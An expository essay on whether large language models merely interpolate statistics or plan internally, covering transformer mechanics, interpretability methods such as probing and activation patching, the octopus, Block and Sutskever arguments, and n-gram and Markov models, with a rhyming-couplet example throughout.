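# Language models as statistical interpolators or as systems that plan and reason internally

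## How a language model produces text and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write answers by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People disagree about what happens inside the program between one word and the next. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the company Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The question is whether it chose "rabbit" when it reached the end of the line or earlier.

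The model can be described as a statistical interpolator that combines patterns from its training text into a likely next word at every step. In this description, it produced "rabbit" at the last step because the word rhymes with "grab it" and goes with carrots. The other description is that the network had already computed an internal representation of "rabbit" before the second line began, and that this representation shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

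The finished couplet is consistent with both explanations. *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison of planning across language models, notes that rhymed verse needs only limited planning and that earlier poetry generators worked with fairly simple tools. Developers cannot tell which explanation is right from a model's design either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that people do not program these models directly, and that the models learn their strategies during training and encode them in the billions of computations they perform for every word. Answering the question requires examining those computations, which takes some knowledge of how the models work.

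### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Text is made up of tokens, which the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. English tokens mostly correspond to words, often with a space attached. Tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the twelve German words of an Einstein title become 27 tokens, three of them for "Trägheit" (inertia). Special characters are also tokens, so the line break between the couplet's two lines is a token with its own position.

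Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

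The network outputs only these probabilities. To produce text, a separate procedure draws one token at random according to them, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the network then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the procedure draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59; at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. In the limiting case, called greedy decoding, the procedure always takes the most probable token and gives the same text on every run. Lindsey and colleagues generated their couplet with greedy decoding, so "rabbit" did not come from a random draw.

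### The training loss

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The training program runs the model on a passage of real text and computes a loss at each position. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next in the passage.

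Suppose the passage continues "So long and thanks for all". The model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the passage had continued with "that", which had a probability of 0.08, the loss would have been about 2.53. If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. In gradient descent, the program averages the loss over many tokens, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average, and makes those changes. If they raise the probability of "all" to 0.60, the loss on that token falls to about 0.51. At the next position, the program supplies the real token as context, regardless of what the model predicted.

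The formula doesn't include how the network computes its probabilities, so two networks that work quite differently inside would have the same loss if they gave the same probability to every actual token.

### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current large language models use a network design called the transformer. At each token position, it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At the bottom of the network, this vector encodes little more than the token at that position. A stack of layers then adds to it, and at the top a single matrix multiplication converts it into scores for the next token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability study of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and other models, describes it as a shared memory that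 every layer reads from and writes to. The numbers that the network computes at a particular layer and position are called its activations. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, activations vary with the text.

A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. For the position it is updating, the network computes a query vector; for that position and each earlier one, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The better a key matches the query (measured by their dot product, scaled and passed through a softmax), the more weight the corresponding value gets. In the notation of an August 2025 draft of the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin, the outcome for position i within one attention head is

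head_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij v_j,

where v_j is the value vector at position j and α_ij its weight. A layer has several such heads working in parallel, each with its own parameters. The condition j ≤ i matters a good deal here: a position can draw on itself and on what came before, never on what comes after. The textbook's example is "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken; change the last word to "wide" and "it" means the road. When the network computes its vector at "it", the deciding word is still out of reach, so the vector may carry something of both.

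The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), also called the feedforward layer. It works on each position separately, passing the vector through a bank of simple units called neurons and adding the result back to the vector.

The easiest way to see how much the layers contribute is to remove them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers small enough to analyse completely. A network with no layers can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one attention layer, without an MLP, lets an earlier token make a particular continuation of the current token more likely. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers of attention and MLPs, and the 2021 paper described a full account of a model like that as a very long way off. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that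 even their successful case studies captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms in the model they studied.

The fixed number of layers in a language model bears directly on the "rabbit" example. A forward pass, meaning one run of the network from the input text to the probabilities for one next token, goes through the same layers whether the continuation is obvious or hard. This limits how many steps the network can carry out one after another before it must produce a token.

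The other property is that later positions can read earlier activations. At the end of the second line, attention can still draw on the vectors at the line break after the first line. Those vectors are the same whether the software stores them or recomputes them, because later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. If the network had worked out something about "rabbit" at the line break, that result would still be available at the end of the second line, although no word in the text would show it. The design therefore allows the model to choose the rhyme early but does not require it, since the same network could also do all the relevant work at the last position.

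### Training after pretraining

The training on raw text described so far is called pretraining, and models that people talk to go through further stages after it. The next is instruction tuning, in which developers continue training with the same loss on a collection of instructions and suitable responses. They then use preference data, in which people have usually labelled one of two responses to a prompt as accepted and the other as rejected, and train the model to make the accepted one more likely. One method for this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The August 2026 draft of the textbook adds reinforcement learning for reasoning to the list of standard later stages.

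The claim that a chatbot "was only trained to predict the next word" is therefore true of a pretrained base model but out of date for the deployed product, although the product still writes by drawing tokens from next-token probabilities. Later training also changes the network's internal activations. The study of verbalizable representations compared a model before and after this training and found that the later version had activations corresponding to an assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, at positions where the network was still processing the user's message.

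### Probes, features, patching and steering

Activations come as long lists of numbers without labels. Researchers have several ways of finding out what the numbers carry and what they do.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many texts for which some property is known, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, records the activations at one layer and position, and trains the classifier to predict the property from them. If the classifier does well on new texts, the activations at that layer and position contain information about the property.

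Researchers use probes to test for something they have chosen in advance, while sparse features come from a more open search. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, perhaps partly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activity of the first in a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. A unit, or the corresponding direction in the activations, is called a feature if it responds to one recognisable property or concept. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, some tied to specific words and others to broad properties such as sentiment. A person labels each feature after looking at texts on which it is active, so the label is an interpretation. The re-expression is also imperfect, and the difference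 between it and the original activations has no interpretation. The same group uses these features to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another.

In activation patching, an experimenter replaces one of the model's activations and observes the effect on the output. The experimenter runs the model on one text and stores its activations, then starts a run on a second text, substitutes a stored activation at a chosen layer and position, and lets the run continue. For the couplet, one could take the activation at the line break after a first line with a different rhyme, insert it at the line break after "grab it", and see whether the probability of "rabbit" drops. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists averages over many texts, zeros, and activations from a run on a perturbed input as possible replacements.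 The technique also appears under other names, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, counts causal tracing and interchange intervention among its forms.

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, often the direction of a feature, to see how the output changes. Subtracting the vector weakens whatever it represents. Unlike in ordinary patching, the experimenter chooses how large the change is, and it can be large. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues tried to make the model give a synonym where the prompt called for an antonym. The output switched only when the synonym features were set to about four times their activation on a normal prompt. This shows that the network responds to the features, but it is weaker evidence about what they do at their usual strength.

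### Why changing an activation is better evidence than reading it

Suppose a probe can predict "rabbit" from the activation at the line break far more often than chance. The model may still not have selected the word at that point. The activation may contain only the sound of "grab it" and the topic of carrots, and the probe could infer "rabbit" from those two clues even if the network does not do so until the end of the line. The probe would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test this by editing the activation. If changing only the activation at the line break changes the last word of the next line, then something at that position was affecting the word.

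*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast, with probing on the side of correlation, but overstates the strength of patching by crediting it with "definitive causal claims". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied how they corrupted the input and how they measured the effect, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

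An edit can also create an effect that the network does not ordinarily produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when researchers patch just one direction within an activation. Suppose one direction varies from text to text but has no influence on the output, while a second would influence the output but is always zero on ordinary text. One text has the activation (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0). Patching the first text with the second along the diagonal between the two directions gives (0, −1). The second direction is no longer zero, so the output changes, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model relies on information along the diagonal when it processes ordinary text. Replacing the whole activation would have given (−1, 0), with no change in the output. Researchers who make a narrow edit therefore need to check whether the network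 could have produced the resulting activation by itself.

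## What the training objective and fluent output can show

People who argue about language models often start from two facts they can check without looking inside the network: developers trained the model to predict tokens, and the model writes well. Sceptics conclude from the training that the model only does surface statistics, while their opponents conclude from the writing that it must contain some structured picture of what it writes about. If either argument worked, it would settle the "rabbit" question without any probing or patching.

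### From the training objective to surface statistics

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers trained the system only to predict the next token.
2. A system trained only to predict tokens can learn only which tokens tend to occur together.
3. The system therefore works by surface statistics, and does not represent facts, compute intermediate results or plan.

The first premise is out of date for chatbots because of their later training, but correcting it changes few minds. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reports that when the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out the later training, commenters answered that it only added layers to a machine that still basically ran on next-token prediction. They have a point, because the finished chatbot still writes by next-token prediction, so the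 argument depends on the second premise.

The best-known defence of something like that premise comes from two linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. Form, in their definition, is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language:

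M ⊆ E × I,

the set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding is getting from e to i. For "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window in a room. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across contexts, and this must also connect to something outside language, for instance by being true or false of a world. A body of text contains the expressions but neither the intents nor the conventional meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner with only the text has too little to recover either relation from.

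Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it cannot try the design. It repeats what B used to say to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!", and A accepts the reply. Later, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer.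 When Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Two further thought experiments don't involve the creative thinking that the bear example requires. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs, and then has to execute a program. In the other, it trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photos, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are unfair. They say the tests are impossible because of what is missing from the training data.

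This puts the limit in the data, whereas the sceptical argument puts it in the prediction task. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text accompanied by photos or records of interaction. They also accept that real code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state the output that code should give for a certain input, but they think a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That condition seems too strong. A model trained to predict the whole file also has to predict the expected value in each test, and correct predictions lower its loss whether or not anyone has told it what a test is.

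The bear scene has a similar weakness. O listened to two people who had never discussed bears, while a large model trains on a lot of what people have written about fending off animals. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that this advice still has no connection to any real bear, but they would then have to give up the prediction that a system trained on form will produce answers that reveal its lack of understanding.

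Their argument also leaves open most of what might happen inside the network. They cite studies in which models learned about subject–verb agreement and about which words in a sentence depend on which, and they allow that a model could perhaps learn a kind of deep syntax from form alone. Choosing a rhyme early similarly requires only relations between tokens. If B had often sent A couplets, O could have learned to choose the last word first and write towards it without knowing what the word referred to. The octopus argument can therefore be right about meaning even if the model plans.

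"Stochastic parrot" is a stronger description. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities of how they combine and without reference to meaning. Much of the paper concerns the costs and harms of large models, and the phrase appears in a passage on why people mistake machine text for communication. The claim that the system works without reference to meaning rests partly on the octopus argument, which the paper cites. That argument doesn't support "haphazardly stitching together", which describes a mechanism, because O could be ignorant of coconuts and still use a method that isn't haphazard.

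Bender has kept to this position. In an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she answers the objection that models write new sentences. She says "stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution, so the parroting need not be verbatim. She adds that a model always works with "what's a likely next word", and that its output is true or useful only by chance. "Chance" is the wrong word, because if a model names the right capital for country after country under greedy decoding, its parameters cause that success, even if nothing in the model refers to any country.

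### Why an objective does not fix a mechanism

The usual reply to the sceptical argument is that its second premise is false. The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so training can favour any internal method that improves them. Alexander compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but a person working on a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same evolved brain to choose celibacy.

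Alexander's closer comparison is with predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. He considers this a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. In his deliberately simplified example, a child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Once the child has learned, it just adds. In this analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution, next-token prediction to predictive coding, and the structures that training builds to a person's knowledge and thoughts.

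Alexander also cites a study by an Anthropic team of how Claude predicts where a line will break on a page. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. A shallow method would rely on how often a line break follows the previous token. According to him, the team found that the model represents quantities involved in the task along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves in a way that corresponds to multiplying or comparing numbers.

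This is enough to defeat the second premise, but it shows only that training on prediction is compatible with both planning and its absence. Alexander goes further and suggests that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world-model, "the same as yours". The comparison with evolution cannot support that. It works for people because we already know from other evidence that they do arithmetic and make plans. We could not infer this from evolution alone, because reproductive success also shaped mushrooms, which do neither.

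The best answer to Alexander is that brains and language models predict different things, although their learning rules are similar. A brain predicts sensory input from the surrounding world, so if it is wrong about a tiger, seeing and feeling the tiger soon corrects it. A language model predicts text that people chose to write about tigers. Bender and Koller report evidence that the type of input matters a good deal when children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief interaction with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. However, these studies are about children, and a network trained on trillions of tokens may not need the same kind of input.

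Bender made a related point in the October 2024 interview, after an interviewer repeated a philosopher's joke that he, too, thinks one word after the next. She replied that people always experience form and meaning together, while a language model's training data consists of sequences of letters. This applies less well to models that also train on images. Bender accepts that such models may have some mapping between text and image, but warns that fluent text makes people believe there is more to it than there is.

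If this answer is right, it limits what a model's internal structures can be about. They might track how people write about tigers but not tigers themselves. They could still be elaborate enough for the model to select a word several tokens before writing it.

### From fluent output to internal structure

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, is most associated with the opposite argument. He gave a well-known version in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* dates to the day after GPT-4's launch in March 2023. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he argues that a network learning to predict the next word in many different texts has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress their statistical correlations really well, even though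 it may seem to learn only the correlations. He describes text as a projection of the world and calls what the network learns a world model.

Knowing how often different numbers have followed the word "Total" helps little in predicting the total on a new shop receipt, but adding up the prices gives it exactly. If a network has to predict many such receipts with a limited number of parameters, it will reach a lower loss by adding than by storing a list of past totals.

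As a general argument, this becomes:

1. The model predicts text very well.
2. Predicting text very well requires a representation of the process that produced the text.
3. The model therefore contains such a representation.

People still use this argument. In an August blog post, *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, Miessler (2026) presents the 2023 clip as support for his long-held view that modern AI creates a world model.

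People often replace the first premise with a looser one, that the model's output is fluent and coherent. This is much weaker evidence, because readers supply some of the coherence themselves. Bender, Gebru and colleagues explain that people interpret a stranger's text by building a partial model of the writer, and that they do the same when there is no writer. A did this when she took the octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!", as a comment on her catapult.

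People can treat even a simple program as if it understands them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one that imitated a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block later described how it worked. The program searched the user's input for keywords from a ranked list, swapped "you" and "me", and gave a stock reply when nothing matched. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the word "father" outranked "everybody" and the program returned "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

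Sutskever's own version avoids this problem because it concerns prediction, and a charitable reader cannot lower a model's loss.

The second premise is harder to defend, partly because it is unclear what "the process that produced the text" includes. New Savanna, a blog, objects that Sutskever conflates the world with the minds of people who write about it. On this view, prediction might lead a model to approximate how writers think and use words, but gives it no access to the world itself. This applies the octopus argument to world models. The objection does little to weaken the case for planning, because if poets pick their rhymes first, doing so is part of the process that produced the poems.

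The argument also depends on what counts as predicting text "very well", since no model predicts it perfectly. A network could reach a low loss with a mixture of memorised phrases, grammar and a few well-represented processes, and the argument does not show which of these produced a given part of the output. The network could also learn what finished couplets look like without learning how poets write them.

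Sutskever's later remarks fit a mixed picture better than a strong reading of his premise. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he disputed the claim that next-token prediction could never surpass human performance. In November 2025, he told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. A network can contain a real representation of something and still apply it unreliably, in which case good predictions on familiar text are weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar text.

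### Block's lookup machine

Sutskever's premise uses the word "requires", but Block had already described a machine that shows the requirement is not a logical one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers who list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has finitely many words. The programmers keep only the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

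The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence A, it finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The person types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for the whole hour, whatever the person types. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation.

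Block was arguing against a view derived from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses by teletype and tries to tell a machine from a person. On this view, intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, so if it is not intelligent, the view is false, and whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies. The example is relevant to language models because it is logically possible for a system to reply perfectly in every possible conversation without planning at all.

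An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block works through the numbers. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100. The number of strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Merging strings with the same beginning into one branching tree saves a great deal of space, but the total still grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence.

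Claims about actual language models are empirical, so the size does matter for them. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Even if a different conversation had started at every one of those tokens, the training text would contain only about one in 10¹⁴⁸⁷ of the possible conversations. When a model replies sensibly in a conversation that nobody has had before, it cannot be looking up that conversation. Sutskever is therefore right at least that the model must have some way of handling cases that are not in its training text.

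A complete table would be impossibly large, but this doesn't establish what the model does instead, because a system that plans is not the only alternative. Block himself suggests a hybrid for a machine that only has to converse as well as most people, who misread things, get bored and ramble. It would combine a fairly small number of stored conversation trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Models built from word counts also fit on a computer and produce sentences that are in no corpus.

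Bender and Koller use the same arithmetic to argue against language models. People constantly come up with new things to communicate, so the octopus in their thought experiment would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. They allow that memorising might earn high scores on tests that don't demand perfection, but doubt that it leads to human-like understanding. Sutskever agrees that no table could be big enough, but he takes good prediction as a sign that the system has learned more than a table, while Bender and Koller expect a system trained on form to fail eventually. They disagree about how such a system will perform on new cases, which can be tested.

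Someone might try to defend the inference from output to intelligence by writing the size limit into the definition of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. The amended definition would call a system intelligent if it replies sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that anyone who adopts this definition concedes his point, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. Anyone who argues that a language model must have internal structure because a table would be too big also concedes it, because that argument relies on a fact about the machine as well as its output.

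Block also describes a second machine that may meet the size condition. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and computes, moment by moment, what your fingers would type. It has no list of replies, and to run for a year instead of an hour, it solves the same equations more times. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because it computes trajectories and does no philosophy, though he admits that this needs some discussion. But the machine contains a very complete representation of the process that produced the text, so a person could fully accept Sutskever's conclusion and still deny that the system is intelligent. Researchers can also find out whether a model represents or plans something without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

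### How "predicts tokens" and "plans" can both be true

The particle machine could be both computing trajectories and answering a question, because the two descriptions explain different things about it. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of such cases in his 1982 book *Vision*, which distinguishes three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The task level, which Marr called computational, covers what the system computes and why. The algorithm level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and which steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

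Marr used a cash register as an example. The same levels apply to a language model that is writing a couplet:

| Level | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Adds up prices | Gives a probability to every possible next token |
| Algorithm | Adds digit by digit and carries | Selects "rabbit" early and writes towards it, or finds a rhyme at the last word |
| Implementation | Gears or transistors | Chips that carry out the transformer's arithmetic |

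A language model's task is to predict tokens, and the algorithm it uses to do so could involve planning. A model can both predict tokens and plan, just as a cash register can carry the one by moving gears. People who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind before they finish the line, so a model that did the same might well predict their words better.

"Stochastic parrot" is different, because stitching together remembered sequences is also an algorithm. It is therefore an alternative to planning as an explanation of how the model wrote a particular line, though a model might use one method for one line and the other for the next.

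Alexander's levels are easy to confuse with Marr's, which all describe the finished system. Alexander describes a history in which a company designed a training process that shaped a network. Someone who rejects predictive coding as a theory of the brain can still accept that a token predictor might plan.

Distinguishing levels of description shows only that both descriptions may be true. The word "plan", used loosely enough, applies even to a thermostat, so a description at the algorithm level is meaningful only if it could turn out to be wrong.

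### Tests for a better description

One test of a description is whether it predicts what the system will do in new cases, including its errors. Errors are particularly useful because rival descriptions often predict the same correct answers. Bender and Koller report a good example from 2019 involving BERT, a Google language model that learned by predicting missing words. BERT scored well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it relied on overlap between the two sentences. That shortcut often works, but it would also wrongly treat "The dog chased the cat" as following from "The dog was chased by the cat". They built sentence pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and BERT's accuracy fell significantly below chance.

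A system that was guessing would have scored around chance. A score below chance suggests that the system used a systematic method that gave wrong answers on the new sentences, as the shallow description predicted. In another 2019 study that Bender and Koller cite, Niven and Kao added altered examples to a test of argument comprehension, each with one piece negated, so that particular words no longer helped predict the answer. BERT's performance fell to chance. These results cover an early model and two tasks and cannot be generalized to current models, but they are the kind of evidence needed to support the parrot description.

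Behaviour alone is not enough to show how a system works, since the programmers of Block's machine could copy Aunt Bertha's mistakes along with her good replies. A description should therefore also cover which internal changes will alter the output, and how. If someone deletes every string that begins with A, B, C from Block's list, the machine breaks down in conversations that begin that way and works as before in all others. In a system with the same output that composes its replies by a general procedure, damage to the part that handles negation should cause similar mistakes across many conversations.

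In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Northeastern University computer scientist David Bau reduces much of his field to asking what information a network contains and what information it uses. He points out that these questions are unusually practical to study in artificial networks, because a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a few minutes, while it can take neuroscientists five years to look at a handful of neurons.

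If the model plans the couplet's rhyme in advance, replacing its representation of "rabbit" at the line break with that of another suitable word should make it end the line with that word and change some of the earlier words to lead up to it. If the model only looks for a rhyme when it reaches the last word, the earlier words should not change to suit the new ending. A model that leaves the rhyme until last should also be more likely than one that plans to begin a sentence that no rhyming word fits.

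## Markov chains and models built from word counts

The simplest statistical way to write text is to count which words follow which and draw each new word according to the counts. People who dismiss a language model as "just a Markov chain" usually have a program like this in mind. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's next square depends on the current square and the roll of the die, not on how the player got there.

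An n-gram model treats text in the same way. It assumes that the next word depends only on the n − 1 words before it, which are its context, and it takes the probabilities from a corpus, meaning a collection of texts. If c is the context and w is a possible next word, then

P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c).

A bigram model (n = 2) has one word of context, and a trigram model (n = 3) has two.

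### A bigram model of three sentences

Suppose the whole corpus is "the rabbit saw the carrot", "the rabbit ate the carrot" and "the dog saw the rabbit". With a marker at the start and end of each sentence, the counts are:

| Previous word | Next word (count) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | the (3) | 1 |
| the | rabbit (3), carrot (2), dog (1) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| rabbit | saw (1), ate (1), end (1) | 1/3 each |
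| saw | the (2) | 1 |
| ate | the (1) | 1 |
| dog | saw (1) | 1 |
| carrot | end (2) | 1 |

To write a sentence, the program begins at the start marker, draws a word from that row, moves to the row for the new word and continues until it draws the end marker. One possible result is "the dog saw the carrot", which has a probability of

1 × 1/6 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/18.

This sentence isn't in the corpus, so even a table with seven rows can write something new.

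Most of its output is poor, though. The program produces just "the carrot" with probability 1/3 and just "the rabbit" with probability 1/6, so half of its sentences stop after two words. When it reaches "carrot", its state doesn't record whether the sentence already has a verb.

Lengthening the context to three words (n = 4) fixes this, but the program can then write only the three sentences in the corpus, each with a probability of 1/3. It can no longer write "The dog saw the carrot" because "dog saw the" occurs only once, before "rabbit".

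### Markov's letters and Shannon's sentences

The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov published the first analysis of this kind in 1913. He took 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* and sorted them into vowels and consonants. There were 8,638 vowels, so the probability that a letter picked at random was a vowel was 0.43. That probability fell to 0.13 after a vowel and rose to 0.66 after a consonant. Markov wanted an example of dependent events that still obey laws mathematicians had proved for independent events, and he wasn't trying to generate text.

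Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used such chains to produce text in 1948. When he drew letters according to their frequency in English, he got strings like "OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS". When each letter depended on the previous two, he got "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID", which is mostly nonsense but easy to pronounce. He then drew whole words by frequency alone and got "REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT". When each word depended on the one before, he got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

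Shannon generated text in which each letter depended on the one before, without compiling a table. He opened a book at random, picked a letter, turned to another page, read until he found the same letter and wrote down the one that followed it. He used the same method with words, but stopped at one word of context because using two would have taken too much work.

His samples get better as the context grows, so it might seem that a computer could write as well as a chatbot by using longer and longer contexts.

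### Why counting runs out

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possible contexts of three words. Even if each of the 1.5 × 10¹³ or so tokens in Llama 3.1 405B's training text began a different three-word context, that text would contain only 12% of the possible ones. For four-word contexts, the figure is 0.00024%.

The number of possible contexts somewhat overstates the difficulty, because most of them are strings like "carrot of the" that hardly anyone would write. But real text has the same problem when contexts are a few words longer. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. At each position, they looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that occurred anywhere in the corpus. The median was six tokens, so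 a table of counts usually has no entry for a longer context.

The traditional remedy is backoff, which shortens the context until the corpus contains a match. In the small corpus above, "dog" never comes before "ate", so the bigram model gives "the dog ate the carrot" a probability of zero. A model with backoff would drop "dog" from the context and use the overall frequency of "ate", which avoids the zero but loses the information that a dog is the subject.

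Infini-gram applies backoff without a fixed limit on context length, always using the longest context that appears in the corpus. A complete table of counts would be too large to store (for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token sequences alone would take 28 terabytes), so the program keeps a sorted index of the corpus and counts matches on demand. On the human-written documents, it gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a conventional 5-gram model.

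Many of the tokens in the 47% are nearly determined by the text before them. Infini-gram was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus" and names such as "Trinity College" once they had started, but poor at recalling facts, such as predicting how a name begins. When at least 15 tokens of context matched, it was right more than 75% of the time.

These results also affect how to interpret evidence of copying. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of index to search the 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open language model for phrases from its answers. They found that one step in its correct solution to a competition maths problem appeared word for word in the training data. They warn that such a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A match of five or six tokens is particularly weak evidence, because most text that people write also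 has matches of that length in a large corpus.

### Every language model is a Markov chain

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows formally that a transformer is a Markov chain, though it isn't an n-gram model in the usual sense. The model accepts at most K tokens at once, its context window, from a vocabulary of T tokens. Each possible text of up to K tokens is one state. The chain moves by appending the next token and, once the window is full, dropping the oldest one. The next state depends only on the present state, because the present state contains all the text that the model uses.

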